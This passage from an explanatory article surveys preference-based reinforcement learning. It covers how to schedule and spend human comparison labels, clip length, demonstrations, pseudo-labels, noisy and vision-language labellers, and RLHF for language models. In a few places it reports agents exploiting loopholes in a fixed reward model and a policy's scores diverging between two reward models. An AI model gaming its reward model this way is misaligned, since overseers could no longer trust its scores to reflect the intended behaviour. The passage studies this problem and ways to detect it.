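| Cheetah run | 50 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Cheetah run | 500 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Quadruped walk | 500 | 0.56 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
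| Button press | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Button press | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Sweep into | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Sweep into | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

Meta-Reward-Net clearly beat PEBBLE only on Walker walk with 50 labels and on Quadruped walk. For Quadruped walk with 50 labels, the main table of the 2024 paper gives Meta-Reward-Net 0.83 and contrastive REED 0.31, but that paper's appendix and the 2022 paper both give contrastive REED 0.83, so the main table probably has a figure in the wrong column.

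REED's larger gains with few labels suggest that the reward model's main weakness at that stage is generalising poorly from the labelled clips, and that unlabelled experience can help. The two methods change different parts of the refit, so a program could use both.

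## How should a fixed number of labels be spent?

Refitting the reward model well gets more out of each label, but the team still has to decide when to collect the labels. A team with 700 labels could use most of them on the untrained agent or save most for later, and it could spread them over ten sessions or a hundred. Early labels keep the agent from starting in the wrong direction, and later ones cover the behaviour it ends up with.

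### When to ask

Christiano and colleagues asked often at first and less often later. In their robot tasks, 25% of the labels went to clips of an untrained agent. After $T$ steps of training, the labelling rate was proportional to

$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{T + 2{,}000{,}000}.$$

This rate halves by step 2 million and falls to an eighth by step 14 million. In an illustrative run of 14 million steps, the share of the remaining labels that the program has used by step $T$ is

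$$\frac{\ln(1 + T/2{,}000{,}000)}{\ln 8}.$$

With a budget of 700 labels, the program uses the first 175 before training. It uses the next 175 over the first 2 million steps, another 175 over the next 4 million, and the last 175 over the 8 million after that. Half of the 525 labels used during training are gone by about step 3.7 million.

*B-Pref* tested whether it helps to vary the number of labels collected per session. Lee and colleagues ran PEBBLE ten times per schedule, with a perfect scripted labeller and the same total number of labels. The constant schedule kept every session the same size. The decaying schedule started with a session twice that size and then shrank the later ones, while the increasing schedule started at half that size and grew. In most environments neither varying schedule brought a big gain, and Lee and colleagues judged both less effective than the constant one.

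These schedules differed only slightly. In the 700-label example, the rate starts at 3.4 times its average and ends at 0.4 times, in addition to the 175 labels given before training. PEBBLE also explores before its first session, so its early clips are more varied than an untrained agent's. The test suggests that moderate changes in timing matter little, but larger ones can matter. Christiano and colleagues' agents did badly when all the labels came at the start, and in Feng and colleagues' comparison, every method did better on Quadruped walk when its labels were spread over a longer part of training. A constant rate over most of training is therefore a sensible default.

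Labellers don't keep exactly to a labelling schedule. Christiano and colleagues attribute the irregular progress of their Hopper run to one contractor who departed from it.

### How many queries per session

Small sessions let the program use each batch of answers before it picks the next queries, and they reduce the overlap within a batch. However, the labeller spends more time waiting.

The human-labelled Atari runs by Ibarz and colleagues suggest how long a labeller might wait between sessions. The agent took about 1.2 million steps in six hours, and labellers gave about 750 answers an hour. At those rates, the 20,000 steps between PEBBLE's sessions on Walker would take six minutes, and a session of ten queries would take 48 seconds. Someone who gave 100 labels in ten sessions would work for eight minutes and wait for 54. With two sessions of 50 over the same period, the labeller would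 wait just as long, but in one stretch, and could leave and come back once.

With a session every six hours, as in those runs, 50 million steps would take about ten days and some 42 sessions, although providing the 6,800 labels took only nine hours. Under Ibarz and colleagues' declining schedule, the first six hours of training required about 565 labels, or 45 minutes of work, and the last six hours required about 58, or less than five minutes. Christiano and colleagues avoided fixed sessions by running labelling and training at the same time. Their server still occasionally ran out of clips, and they instructed contractors to wait a minute and refresh the page when it did.

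Published session sizes vary widely. Lee and colleagues used 50 to 200 queries every 20,000 or 30,000 steps for locomotion, and 50 or 100 every 5,000 steps for robot arms. Hu and colleagues used as few as ten per session. They also varied the time between sessions on Walker walk, and their method, QPA, outperformed its competitors at every interval they tried. These results don't establish which interval is best.

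In their experiments with people, Hejna and Sadigh (*Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*) trained the agent for longer between sessions. They hoped the agent's behaviour would then show more clearly what the current reward model favoured, which would make up for some inconsistent labels. They made other changes at the same time, so the experiments can't show how much the longer gap helped.

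### How long the clips should be

Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were much more helpful per clip but much less helpful per frame. On the robot tasks, comparing single frames would have required significantly more labels to reach the same performance.

People needed a while to understand even a very short clip. Beyond a certain length, the time they took rose roughly in proportion to the clip's length. Christiano and colleagues tried to choose the shortest length in this proportional range, and used clips of 1.5 seconds for the robots and 1.7 seconds for Atari.

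Suppose people take three seconds to compare two clips of up to 1.5 seconds each, and twice the length of one clip to compare longer ones. In an hour, they can label 1,200 pairs of half-second or 1.5-second clips, or 300 pairs of six-second clips. Cutting the clips from 1.5 seconds to half a second therefore loses information without saving any time. If a label on six-second clips is twice as informative as one on 1.5-second clips, the longer clips provide half as much information per hour.

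A scripted labeller judges clips of any length instantly, so an experiment that counts only labels makes long clips look better than they are. Longer clips do help when rewards are rare. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, both clips in a pair often contain no reward, so the scripted labeller calls a tie.

### Adding demonstrations

According to Ibarz and colleagues, one person's comparisons provide only a few hundred bits of information an hour. A demonstration provides more because it includes an action for every step. Their agent imitated an expert's recorded games before the first query, so even the first clips showed some skill. It kept learning from the recordings throughout training. In some runs, the program also paired each clip from the first 500 queries with a demonstration clip and labelled the demonstration as better, which produced 1,000 extra labels without further human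 work.

Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given performance. With demonstrations, automatic labels and 3,400 ordinary labels, even the worst game had a higher normalised score than the median game with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. The demonstrations for each game contain only 12 to 84 minutes of play, while 3,400 labels take about four and a half hours. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents made no progress without demonstrations. In Qbert, they did better with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels than with 6,800 labels alone.

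An agent that learns from demonstrations risks copying the expert's weaknesses. The expert averaged 641 points in Enduro. Agents that learned only from comparisons reached about 1,600, but those that also used demonstrations and automatic labels reached about 1,200. In Breakout, automatic labels lowered performance because the expert never tunnelled behind the wall of bricks, which is the best way to score. Gradually reducing the pressure to imitate helped in Enduro but hurt in Montezuma's Revenge.

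### Pseudo-labels and cropped clips

A reward model can also label some pairs itself. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) added two techniques to PEBBLE. The first, pseudo-labelling, takes ten unlabelled pairs for every labelled one and keeps those where the reward model gives one clip at least a 99% or 99.9% probability of being preferred. It then trains the model on these predictions as if they were human labels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 99% probability requires the two clips' total rewards to differ by at least 4.6.

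The second technique is the cropping that QPA later borrowed. It assumes that a person would still prefer the same clip in a pair after both are shortened. The program also crops unlabelled pairs. It computes the pseudo-label from the full clips and trains the model on the cropped ones, so the model learns to make consistent predictions for both.

With 400 scripted labels on Window Open, SURF matched an agent trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE had needed 2,500 labels in earlier experiments. On Walker walk with 100 labels, each of SURF's two techniques helped on its own, and using both worked best. The benefit was largest with only 50 or 100 labels.

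The advantage was less consistent when Hu and colleagues ran SURF's published code on other tasks and budgets:

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker walk | 60 | 205 | 544 |
| Walker walk | 150 | 571 | 830 |
| Cheetah run | 60 | 301 | 379 |
| Cheetah run | 100 | 521 | 462 |
| Quadruped run | 600 | 167 | 342 |
| Quadruped run | 1,000 | 410 | 431 |
| Door unlock | 2,000 | 74% | 51% |
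| Drawer open | 3,000 | 58% | 47% |
| Door open | 3,000 | 80% | 50% |

SURF did worse than PEBBLE on all three robot-arm tasks, although success rates varied by about 40 percentage points between runs. Its clearest gains came with few labels, as in Park and colleagues' own tests. Hu and colleagues gave SURF clips of 60 steps before cropping and PEBBLE clips of 50, so each SURF label covered more behaviour. Ibarz and colleagues had tried a different technique for learning from unlabelled Atari clips, but it barely reduced the number of labels needed and it made training less stable.

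Pseudo-labels can reinforce the reward model's mistakes. If the model is 99% sure of a wrong answer, a pseudo-label pushes it further that way with a strength of 0.01, while a correct human label pushes it back with a strength of 0.99. One human label therefore offsets about 100 pseudo-labels, but only if someone labels that kind of pair. Cropping can remove the reason for a label. If a robot falls at the end of a clip, the cropped version may leave out the fall but keep the label "worse".

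### Reusing labels from earlier tasks

Hejna and Sadigh's meta-learning used labels from ten robot-arm tasks. It looked for starting weights $\psi$ that would predict each task's labels well after one step of fitting:

$$\min_\psi \sum_i L\bigl(\psi - \alpha \nabla L(\psi, D_i),\; D_i\bigr).$$

Here $D_i$ is the set of labels for task $i$, $L$ is the loss, and $\alpha$ is the step size. On a new task, the program returns to these starting weights after every feedback session and refits the model on all the new task's labels. This worked better than continuing from the latest weights, as PEBBLE does.

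Agents trained with this method succeeded nearly 100% of the time on almost all of six new tasks, using one-twentieth of PEBBLE's largest label budgets. In a test on a real robot arm, the method's agents pushed a block to an average of 6 cm from one goal and 19 cm from another, compared with 17 cm and 28 cm for PEBBLE's agents.

The twentyfold saving doesn't count the labels for the ten earlier tasks, which a program generated from known rewards. A team that had to pay people for those labels would save money only if it reused the model on enough new tasks. The earlier training can also be unhelpful. When people taught a robot arm to close a door, the pre-trained model encouraged it to grasp the handle first, although slamming the arm into the door was enough. Hejna and Sadigh expect training from scratch to work better when the new task is very different from the earlier ones.

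### Vision-language models as labellers

Vision-language models process both images and text, so they can judge an agent's behaviour against a written description of the task. Some score how similar an image is to the description, which is fast and cheap. Larger models can answer a written question about two images, but they are slower and cost more per query.

*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) warns that similarity scores are often noisy and inconsistent. They depend heavily on the wording of the description and on how closely the images resemble the model's training data. In *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026) therefore use them only for the easier pairs. Their method, ROVED, adds up the similarity scores over each clip and labels the clip with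 the higher total as better. It then checks how likely the reward model thinks this answer is:

- If the answer is fairly likely, the program accepts it.
- If it is extremely unlikely, the program reverses it.
- If it is somewhere in between, the program can send the pair to a more reliable labeller, which may be a person or a large vision-language model.

The program accepts more doubtful answers early in training and becomes stricter later. It also uses the reliable labels to improve the similarity scores.

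On simulated robot-arm tasks, ROVED matched PEBBLE with 50% to 80% fewer reliable labels. Reusing the improved similarity model on related tasks raised the total reduction to between 75% and 90%. The main risk is that the reward model and the similarity model make the same mistake, in which case the program accepts the wrong label and no person sees the pair.

Other projects replace human labels entirely. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses absolute ratings from a vision-language model instead of comparisons. *CoRe* (2026) trains agents without human involvement, but describes obtaining rewards that need little feedback and reliably match people's intentions as a key open problem.

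*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) limits the harm that bad labels can do. It uses the usual loop, with a vision-language model comparing pairs of images. The learned score $\Phi$ then supplements the task's own reward with

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the situations before and after a step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over a whole run, these additions cancel out except at the start and end. In theory, they therefore don't change which policy is best, so wrong labels can slow learning but can't redefine the task. This only works for tasks that already have a reward, even if it is a rare one.

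### When to stop, and what happens next

Stopping when more labels no longer improve the agent can be unreliable, as Hu and colleagues' results with QPA show. On Walker walk, the final return seemed to level off gradually, from 672 with 60 labels to 803 with 100 and 862 with 150. On Cheetah run, it was 653 with 100 labels and 648 with 140. But on Humanoid stand, it was only 79 with 5,000 labels and rose to 467 with 10,000. A team that judged the method by its first 5,000 labels would have stopped too early, even though 5,000 more would cost about $36 at Christiano and colleagues' 2017 estimate. Bıyık and colleagues' stopping rule can also end labelling too early unless the team rechecks it as the agent changes.

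After the last label, the reward model stays fixed while the agent usually continues to train. On Quadruped walk and Quadruped run, QPA's agents initially outperformed agents trained on the true reward, but they stopped improving after labelling ended. When Hu and colleagues collected labels throughout training in another experiment, QPA's agents often learned faster than agents trained on the true reward, and on Quadruped run they also reached a higher score. That experiment also used more labels in total, so the longer schedule may not be the only reason.

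After regular labelling ends, nobody corrects the loopholes that the agent finds, and the predicted reward does not reveal them. To detect them, a team could save a copy of the agent when regular labelling ends and keep a few labels in reserve. Later, people could compare 20 pairs of clips, each with one clip from the saved agent and one from the current agent. If the two agents were equally good, the saved agent would win 15 or more comparisons only about 2% of the time. If it won that many, the team could go back to the saved agent or resume labelling.

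## What happens when labellers err, tie or cannot tell?

Every label uses the same share of the annotation budget, but some labels are much less reliable than others, and selection rules often pick pairs that people find hard to compare. When the reward models disagree about which of two clips is better, the clips may be close in quality, or they may differ in a detail that is easy to miss in a clip lasting a second and a half.

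Choosing queries by mutual information solves part of this problem. The calculation subtracts a term that Bıyık and colleagues interpret as the person's own uncertainty when answering, so it favours pairs that people can answer confidently. However, the program estimates that uncertainty from the reward models' own predictions. If one model gives a 90% chance that the labeller prefers the first clip and another gives 10%, each predicts a clear preference. If the labeller can't follow what is happening on screen, as Christiano and colleagues suspected with short clips of Qbert, the answer may be close to random, and mutual information doesn't account for this.

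### B-Pref's scripted labellers

Lee and colleagues designed the scripted labellers in *B-Pref* to imitate several human weaknesses. Each labeller knows the true reward and answers a query in four steps:

1. If both clips have a total reward below a "skip" threshold, it declines to answer, and the program discards the query.
2. If the totals differ by less than a "tie" threshold, it calls the clips equal.
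3. Otherwise, it picks a clip at random, with the probability below.
4. It reverses its choice with probability $\epsilon$.

The probability in step 3 is a Bradley–Terry model with two extra settings:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(G_1 - G_2)}}, \qquad G = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r_t.$$

Here $r_t$ is the true reward at step $t$ of a clip with $H$ steps. If $\beta$ is zero, the labeller answers at random, and as $\beta$ grows without limit it always picks the clip with the higher $G$. If $\gamma$ is below 1, later steps count for more. The benchmark has a perfect labeller and five others that each change one setting:

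| Labeller | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None | Always picks the clip with the higher total |
| Stoc | $\beta = 1$ | Often wrong on close pairs, rarely on clear ones |
| Mistake | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | Wrong 10% of the time, however clear the pair |
| Myopic | $\gamma = 0.9$ | Judges mostly by the end of the clip |
| Skip | Skip threshold | Declines to compare two bad clips |
| Equal | Tie threshold | Calls a tie when the totals are close |

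The myopic labeller puts 65% of the weight on the last ten steps of a 50-step clip. Both thresholds are 10% of what the current policy earns on average over the length of a clip, so they rise as the agent improves.

Lee and colleagues trained agents with PEBBLE and Preference PPO on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Ties and skips did little harm. On Quadruped, the hardest walking task, agents trained with ties or skips did better than those trained with the perfect labeller. Wrong labels from Stoc and Mistake often led to poor performance. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* that PEBBLE's performance in these tests fell by 20% when 10% of the labels were wrong.

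Allowing ties may help. The perfect labeller never declares one, and it gives the same answer whether the clips' total rewards differ by 0.01 or by 30, so training on its answers pushes the predicted rewards of nearly equal clips apart. Mistakes do a lot of damage because a label changes the reward model most when it contradicts the model's prediction. If the model gives the better clip a 95% chance of being preferred, one mistake cancels 19 correct answers.

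### How real labellers compare

In the 2017 Atari experiments, human labels were often about as effective as 40% fewer scripted ones, so 5,500 human labels were equivalent to about 3,300 scripted labels. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of the labels on closely matched pairs are reversed at random, about $(1-2\epsilon)^2$ of their information remains. By this rough calculation, an error rate of 11% would leave 61%, which would explain the whole shortfall.

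Ibarz and colleagues estimated a human error rate of 5% to 10% in their Atari experiments, which by the same formula would leave 81% to 64% of the information. They found that mistakes at this rate had a minor effect in most games but did serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are so rare that a few wrong labels may spoil much of the evidence about them.

People also differ from scripted labellers in ways that aren't mistakes. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports high rates of disagreement between the two. In one example, a simulated four-legged robot moves through a maze. The human labeller noticed which clip showed it heading in the right direction, while the scripted labeller missed this. On some easy tasks, existing methods did better with scripted labels than with human labels, and the paper warns that scripted tests can be misleading.

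Scripted labels can also give worse results than human ones. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), one method did much worse with scripted labels, while two others performed about the same with both. A ranking of methods based on scripted labels may therefore not hold with human labels.

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared human labels with the true reward on two sets of recordings of a robot hand twirling a pen. The labels disagreed with the reward 60% of the time on one set and 55% on the other. The paper treats this as noise, but random answers would disagree with the reward only about half the time. Unless the excess is due to chance, people were probably judging something that the reward leaves out. If so, more labels would bring the reward model closer to people's preferences and further from the reward researchers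 use to evaluate it.

Reliability also depends on the labelling tool. For *FARPLS* (2024), 42 people each compared 105 pairs of clips of a robot picking up and placing objects. Those who used an interface designed to point out details and help them settle on criteria gave significantly more consistent labels than those who used an ordinary one. They didn't find the work more mentally demanding, but they took significantly longer. A team with a fixed number of labelling hours would have to choose between more labels and more consistent ones.

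Scripted labellers are still useful because they let researchers repeat an experiment many times, change one kind of error at a time, and check whether the algorithm still recovers a known reward. They can't show how often people would make those errors on the pairs the algorithm picks. A perfect scripted labeller can rank clips that look identical to a person, which makes selection rules that favour close pairs look better than they would with human labellers. *B-Pref*'s "Mistake" labeller is more realistic, but its errors are independent, whereas a person who misunderstands a game may misjudge every clip of the same situation. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) adds that people can label far less data than a program, and find some forms of feedback easier to give than others.

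Even small tests with people can be well controlled. *RIME* (2024) compares a noise-resistant method with PEBBLE, and in its test five people each labelled clips for both methods. The program started both training runs together, shuffled their queries into one list, and sent each answer back to the right run. The labellers didn't know which method had produced a clip, so any change in their mood or attention affected both methods alike.

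### Fitting a reward model to doubtful labels

One remedy is to build an error rate into the loss, as Christiano and colleagues did by assuming that 10% of answers are random. They say this helped in early experiments, but their published tests don't isolate its effect. Lee and colleagues tried a related technique, label smoothing, which replaces labels of 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05. It brought only marginal gains on Walker with 500 labels from the "Mistake" labeller.

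This is weak evidence against the 2017 version, because the two techniques treat obvious mistakes differently. When the predicted totals differ by 10, a wrong label has almost no effect under the 2017 assumption, but under label smoothing its gradient still has a magnitude of 0.95. Label smoothing also assumed that 5% of labels were wrong, when the labeller got 10% wrong.

The assumed error rate also affects which queries a program chooses. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) tested this by giving a program either the correct $\beta$ or a default one, set separately for choosing queries and for interpreting answers. When comparisons were much more reliable than the default implied, using the correct value to choose queries made a large difference.

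For example, suppose one reward model puts the first clip ahead by 0.2 and another puts it behind by 0.2. With $\beta = 1$, they predict 55% and 45% probabilities that the labeller prefers the first clip, and the query's mutual information is 0.007 bits. If $\beta$ is really 10, the predictions should be 88% and 12%, and the mutual information is 0.47 bits. A program that assumes $\beta = 1$ would therefore skip a very useful query.

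Another remedy is to filter out suspect labels. *RIME*, as Xie and colleagues describe it, trains a discriminator to separate correct labels from false ones and fits the reward model to the cleaner set. But a labeller's mistake can look just like a correction of the reward model. Suppose the labeller and the reward model are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Half of the labels that contradict the reward model are then correct. Early in training, when the reward model might be right only 70% of the time, 79% of the contradicting labels are correct, so a filter that simply discarded them would lose mostly good labels.

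Xie and colleagues avoid having to identify the wrong labels. Their method keeps every set of reward-model weights that agrees with enough of the labels in each batch. If a batch has $N$ labels and at most a fraction $\gamma$ may be wrong (this $\gamma$ is unrelated to the discount factor), a set of weights must agree with at least

$$\lfloor (1-\gamma)N \rfloor$$

of them, where the brackets mean rounding down. With ten labels and $\gamma = 0.2$, the weights must agree with eight. If the program required agreement with all ten, a single wrong label would permanently rule out the correct reward.

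In practice, the program searches for 16 networks that pass this test for every batch so far. It asks about a pair only if at least five of the 16 disagree with the rest. The table compares the method with a baseline that learns rewards as PEBBLE does. It shows average returns over five runs, with a scripted labeller that gave a fixed share of wrong answers:

| Task (return with the true reward) | Method | No errors | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
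|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swing-up (149) | Baseline | 143 | 101 | 52 | 43 |
| | Batch cutting | 138 | 137 | 131 | 111 |
| Walker walk (473) | Baseline | 444 | 421 | 402 | 277 |
| | Batch cutting | 459 | 441 | 447 | 417 |
| Humanoid stand-up (210) | Baseline | 107 | 86 | 84 | 69 |
| | Batch cutting | 135 | 148 | 118 | 107 |

The advantage at high error rates is large, but Xie and colleagues set $\gamma$ to the true error rate, which a team using human labellers wouldn't know. Guessing too high seems safer than guessing too low. With 20% of labels wrong on Walker, setting $\gamma$ to 30% had little effect on performance, while setting it to zero lowered performance significantly.

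The guarantee that the correct reward survives also requires every batch to stay within the limit. If each label had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, a batch of ten would contain three or more errors 32% of the time. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the correct reward would survive ten batches only about 2% of the time, though similar rewards might remain. The experiments also used a planner that searches for good actions in a simulator, so they don't show how the method works when a policy must adapt to a changing reward.

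Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, have the reward model learn a summary of the preferred clips and reward behaviour for resembling it. On standard sets of recorded behaviour, their method was more stable than others as the share of wrong labels varied. Like other offline tests, these don't measure how labelling errors affect the agent's next clips.

### Choosing questions that people can answer

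A program can also avoid unreliable labels by predicting which pairs will produce them. Under the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, answers always become more reliable as the gap in reward grows. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, argue that people also struggle when two options are so different that they have little in common to compare. They assume that each person has an ideal option. If the squared distances of the two options from this ideal are $d_1$ and $d_2$, the chance of preferring the first is

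$$P(1 \succ 2) = \Phi\left(\frac{d_2 - d_1}{\sigma_0\sqrt{d_1^2 + d_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is an S-shaped function, such as the logistic, and $\sigma_0$ sets the amount of noise.

Suppose someone's ideal driving speed is 20 km/h, $\Phi$ is logistic and $\sigma_0$ is 0.5. They would prefer 19 to 22 about 81% of the time, but would choose almost at random between 10 and 30.2, picking 10 51% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model with $d_2 - d_1$ as the reward gap would predict 98% for the second pair, because its reward gap is larger than the first pair's. Maximising mutual information under the new formula therefore selects pairs a moderate distance apart.

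Nadagouda and colleagues' program constructs the best pair instead of searching a pool for it. On artificial data, it estimated preferences better than random queries and an earlier way of constructing pairs. It also did best at tuning the controller of a simulated mobile robot. These tests show that the method works well if people answer as the formula predicts, but they don't test that assumption directly. An agent in training can't produce every possible pair on request, so the program would have to use the nearest available clips.

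Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAR*, learn from experience which pairs the labeller can answer. Their labeller is a vision-language model that compares two images of a robot arm and may abstain. A small network looks at the features of both images and predicts the chance of getting an answer, $D$. The program then scores each pair by

$$D \times \text{mutual information}.$$

A pair that would give 0.35 bits if answered, but has a 20% chance of an answer, scores 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.07. A pair that would give 0.15 bits with a 90% chance of an answer scores 0.135, so it is a better choice. The program updates the network as new answers and abstentions come in, and fills each batch with pairs that look different from one another.

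Wu and colleagues tested how much visual similarity matters by showing five vision-language models pairs of frames from successful demonstrations. When the frames were one to five steps apart, and so nearly identical, the models abstained on 76% of pairs and were right on only 62% of the rest. When the frames were more than 30 steps apart, the models abstained on 28% of pairs and were right on almost all of the rest.

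On a drawer-opening task, SPEAR needed 960 queries to reach 30% success, while an earlier method with random queries needed 1,640. Labellers abstained on 29.6% of SPEAR's queries and 55.5% of the earlier method's. The two methods used similar numbers of usable answers, 676 and 729, so almost all of the reduction in queries came from avoiding questions that went unanswered.

Wu and colleagues then compared four selection rules on the same task, using a simulated labeller fitted to the vision-language models' behaviour:

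| Selection rule | Success midway | Success at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.1% | 14.0% |
| Mutual information only | 3.3% | 21.0% |
| Chance of an answer only | 21.9% | 69.7% |
| Both multiplied | 58.4% | 80.7% |

Choosing answerable pairs mattered far more than choosing informative ones. Results varied by 13 to 24 percentage points between runs at the end of training, so the final gap between the last two rules could be due to chance. The gap midway through training is more convincing. The simulated labeller may also exaggerate the benefit of choosing answerable pairs. It was more likely to answer when the true rewards of the two clips differed more, so a rule that favoured answerable pairs also favoured pairs that contained a clear success or failure.

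A tie, unlike an abstention, is still a usable label, so these results need not conflict with *B-Pref*, where the best selection rules produced more ties. A labelling tool should therefore offer "equal" and "can't tell" as separate answers, and labellers need to know when to use each. The same scoring could work with people, since a program can record when they press "can't tell", but Wu and colleagues tested it only with vision-language models.

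### Whose preferences, and whom to ask

Labels can conflict even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose 60% of labellers always prefer the faster of two clips and 40% always prefer the smoother one. Their pooled answers look the same as those of a single hesitant labeller, so the reward model learns that the faster clip is better by about 0.4, although nobody in the group has such a weak preference. A rule that selects pairs by predictive entropy would also keep asking about such pairs, because the answers stay hard to predict.

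Liu and colleagues write that a team must first decide what to estimate, such as the average preference, a subgroup's preference, or each person's preference separately. Zhou and Biyik designed their method for a single labeller, and it fitted crowd labels poorly. They leave larger groups to future work.

If labellers share the same preferences but differ in reliability, the program can give each labeller $j$ their own $\beta_j$:

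$$P(1 \succ 2 \mid j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta_j(R_1 - R_2)}}.$$

The selection rule can then score every combination of pair and labeller. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) studies the choice of labeller separately, by drawing pairs at random and picking the labeller whose answer should help the reward model most.

A less reliable labeller can sometimes provide more information than a more reliable one. The Fisher information about the gap in reward between two clips is $\beta_j^2\,p(1-p)$, where $\beta_j$ is labeller $j$'s reliability and $p$ is the chance that they prefer the first clip. If the gap is 1, a labeller with $\beta = 1$ provides about nine times as much information as one with $\beta = 0.3$. If the gap is 5, the less reliable labeller provides twice as much, because the other almost always gives the same answer, which reveals little about the size of the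 gap. Choosing labellers this way requires knowing each person's $\beta$ in advance.

Choosing labellers for their reliability can also change whose preferences the reward model learns. Someone with an unusual but consistent preference will often contradict the shared reward model and so receive a low estimated $\beta$. A program that favours labellers with high $\beta$ will then ask that person less often, and the reward model will move further towards the majority's preferences. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) describes methods that instead balance labellers' perspectives to reflect the wider population.

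## How is the loop used to train language models?

Developers train language models with the same loop, using written answers in place of video clips. The policy is the language model, and each action adds a word or part of a word. In each query, the labeller compares two answers to the same prompt and records which is better. The reward model is usually another language model with a small scoring layer on top. It takes the prompt and the whole answer and outputs a single score, instead of adding up scores for each step.

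A penalty keeps the model near its starting point. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r(x, y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The KL divergence is the average of $\ln(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ over the answers that the model now writes. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 and an answer has become ten times as likely as it was at the start, the penalty takes 0.1 × 2.3 = 0.23 off its reward. Atari agents start with random behaviour, which is not worth preserving. A language model has already learned most of its abilities from huge amounts of text, and the penalty makes it less likely to lose them while chasing the reward model's errors.

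Both answers in a query respond to the same prompt, so the labels don't determine the reward's offset, which can differ from prompt to prompt. This does no harm if the learning algorithm only compares answers to the same prompt. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses such an algorithm, RLOO, which compares each answer's score with the average score of the other answers to that prompt. If three answers score 7, 4 and 1, the first is 4.5 above the average of the other two. Adding 4 to all three scores leaves these differences unchanged.

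Pre-training also makes the first queries more useful, because a language model's first answers are already fluent, while an untrained robot just twitches. But refitting a language model's reward model takes much more computation than refitting a robot's, because it is itself a large network. Huang and colleagues call retraining it at every step "computationally prohibitive". Developers therefore tend to work in long rounds or update only a small part of the reward model.

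### Weekly updates

The AI company Anthropic ran an early version of this loop. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model and chose between two replies at every turn. They picked the better reply when collecting helpfulness data, but for harmlessness data they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply.

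Bai and colleagues collected the labels in three stages. The first covered replies from the initial models, and the second covered replies that an early reward model had picked as the best of several. In the third, they retrained the reward model and the policy about once a week on fresh labels, then gave crowdworkers the new policy to talk to.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the models trained with weekly updates to models trained on a fixed set of labels. The weekly conversations also contained more high-quality replies, as judged by Anthropic's reward models, so a reward model could learn from later labels to tell good replies from very good ones. More labels alone might have produced some of this gain, so Bai and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison with datasets of the same size. Crowdworkers preferred the final model's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the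 time, though Bai and colleagues warn that this may not hold for real-world tasks.

Another of their experiments shows why a fixed reward model becomes less reliable as a policy trains against it. They split the fixed labels in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against only one of them. The two reward models gave the policy similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used for training gave higher scores than the other. The gap probably understates reward exploitation, since two models fitted to the same kind of labels are likely to share some mistakes.

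*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) applied a similar loop to a model with 7 billion parameters, using simulated labels. In each of three rounds, the program retrained the reward model on all the labels so far, then trained the policy again from its original starting point. The final model beat models trained on a fixed dataset. Restarting the policy takes more computing than continuing from the latest version, but it discards any exploits learned from an earlier reward model.

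### Rounds of training in 2026

Training in rounds had become standard by the time Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024. Interconnects' *frontier model post training* describes a new default recipe that uses several rounds of training and generation to reach the best model. It adds that synthetic data can be better than human data, especially for demonstrations of difficult tasks.

Lambert (2026) describes much the same cycle in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, a lecture from December. In each round, models write new answers and a reward model or a language-model judge scores them. Developers then train the models on the results, using reinforcement learning or one of the simpler methods described below. The largest reinforcement learning runs use more than 10,000 processors for weeks.

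Lambert also shows an estimate that reinforcement learning and other training after pre-training grew from 5% to 55% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing between early 2024 and late 2026. This figure includes training on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer without human comparisons, so it doesn't show that preference labelling has grown at the same rate.

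Lambert's textbook describes AI-generated data as increasingly replacing human annotation, though without quantifying the change. In the four 2026 studies described below, models supplied all the new labels.

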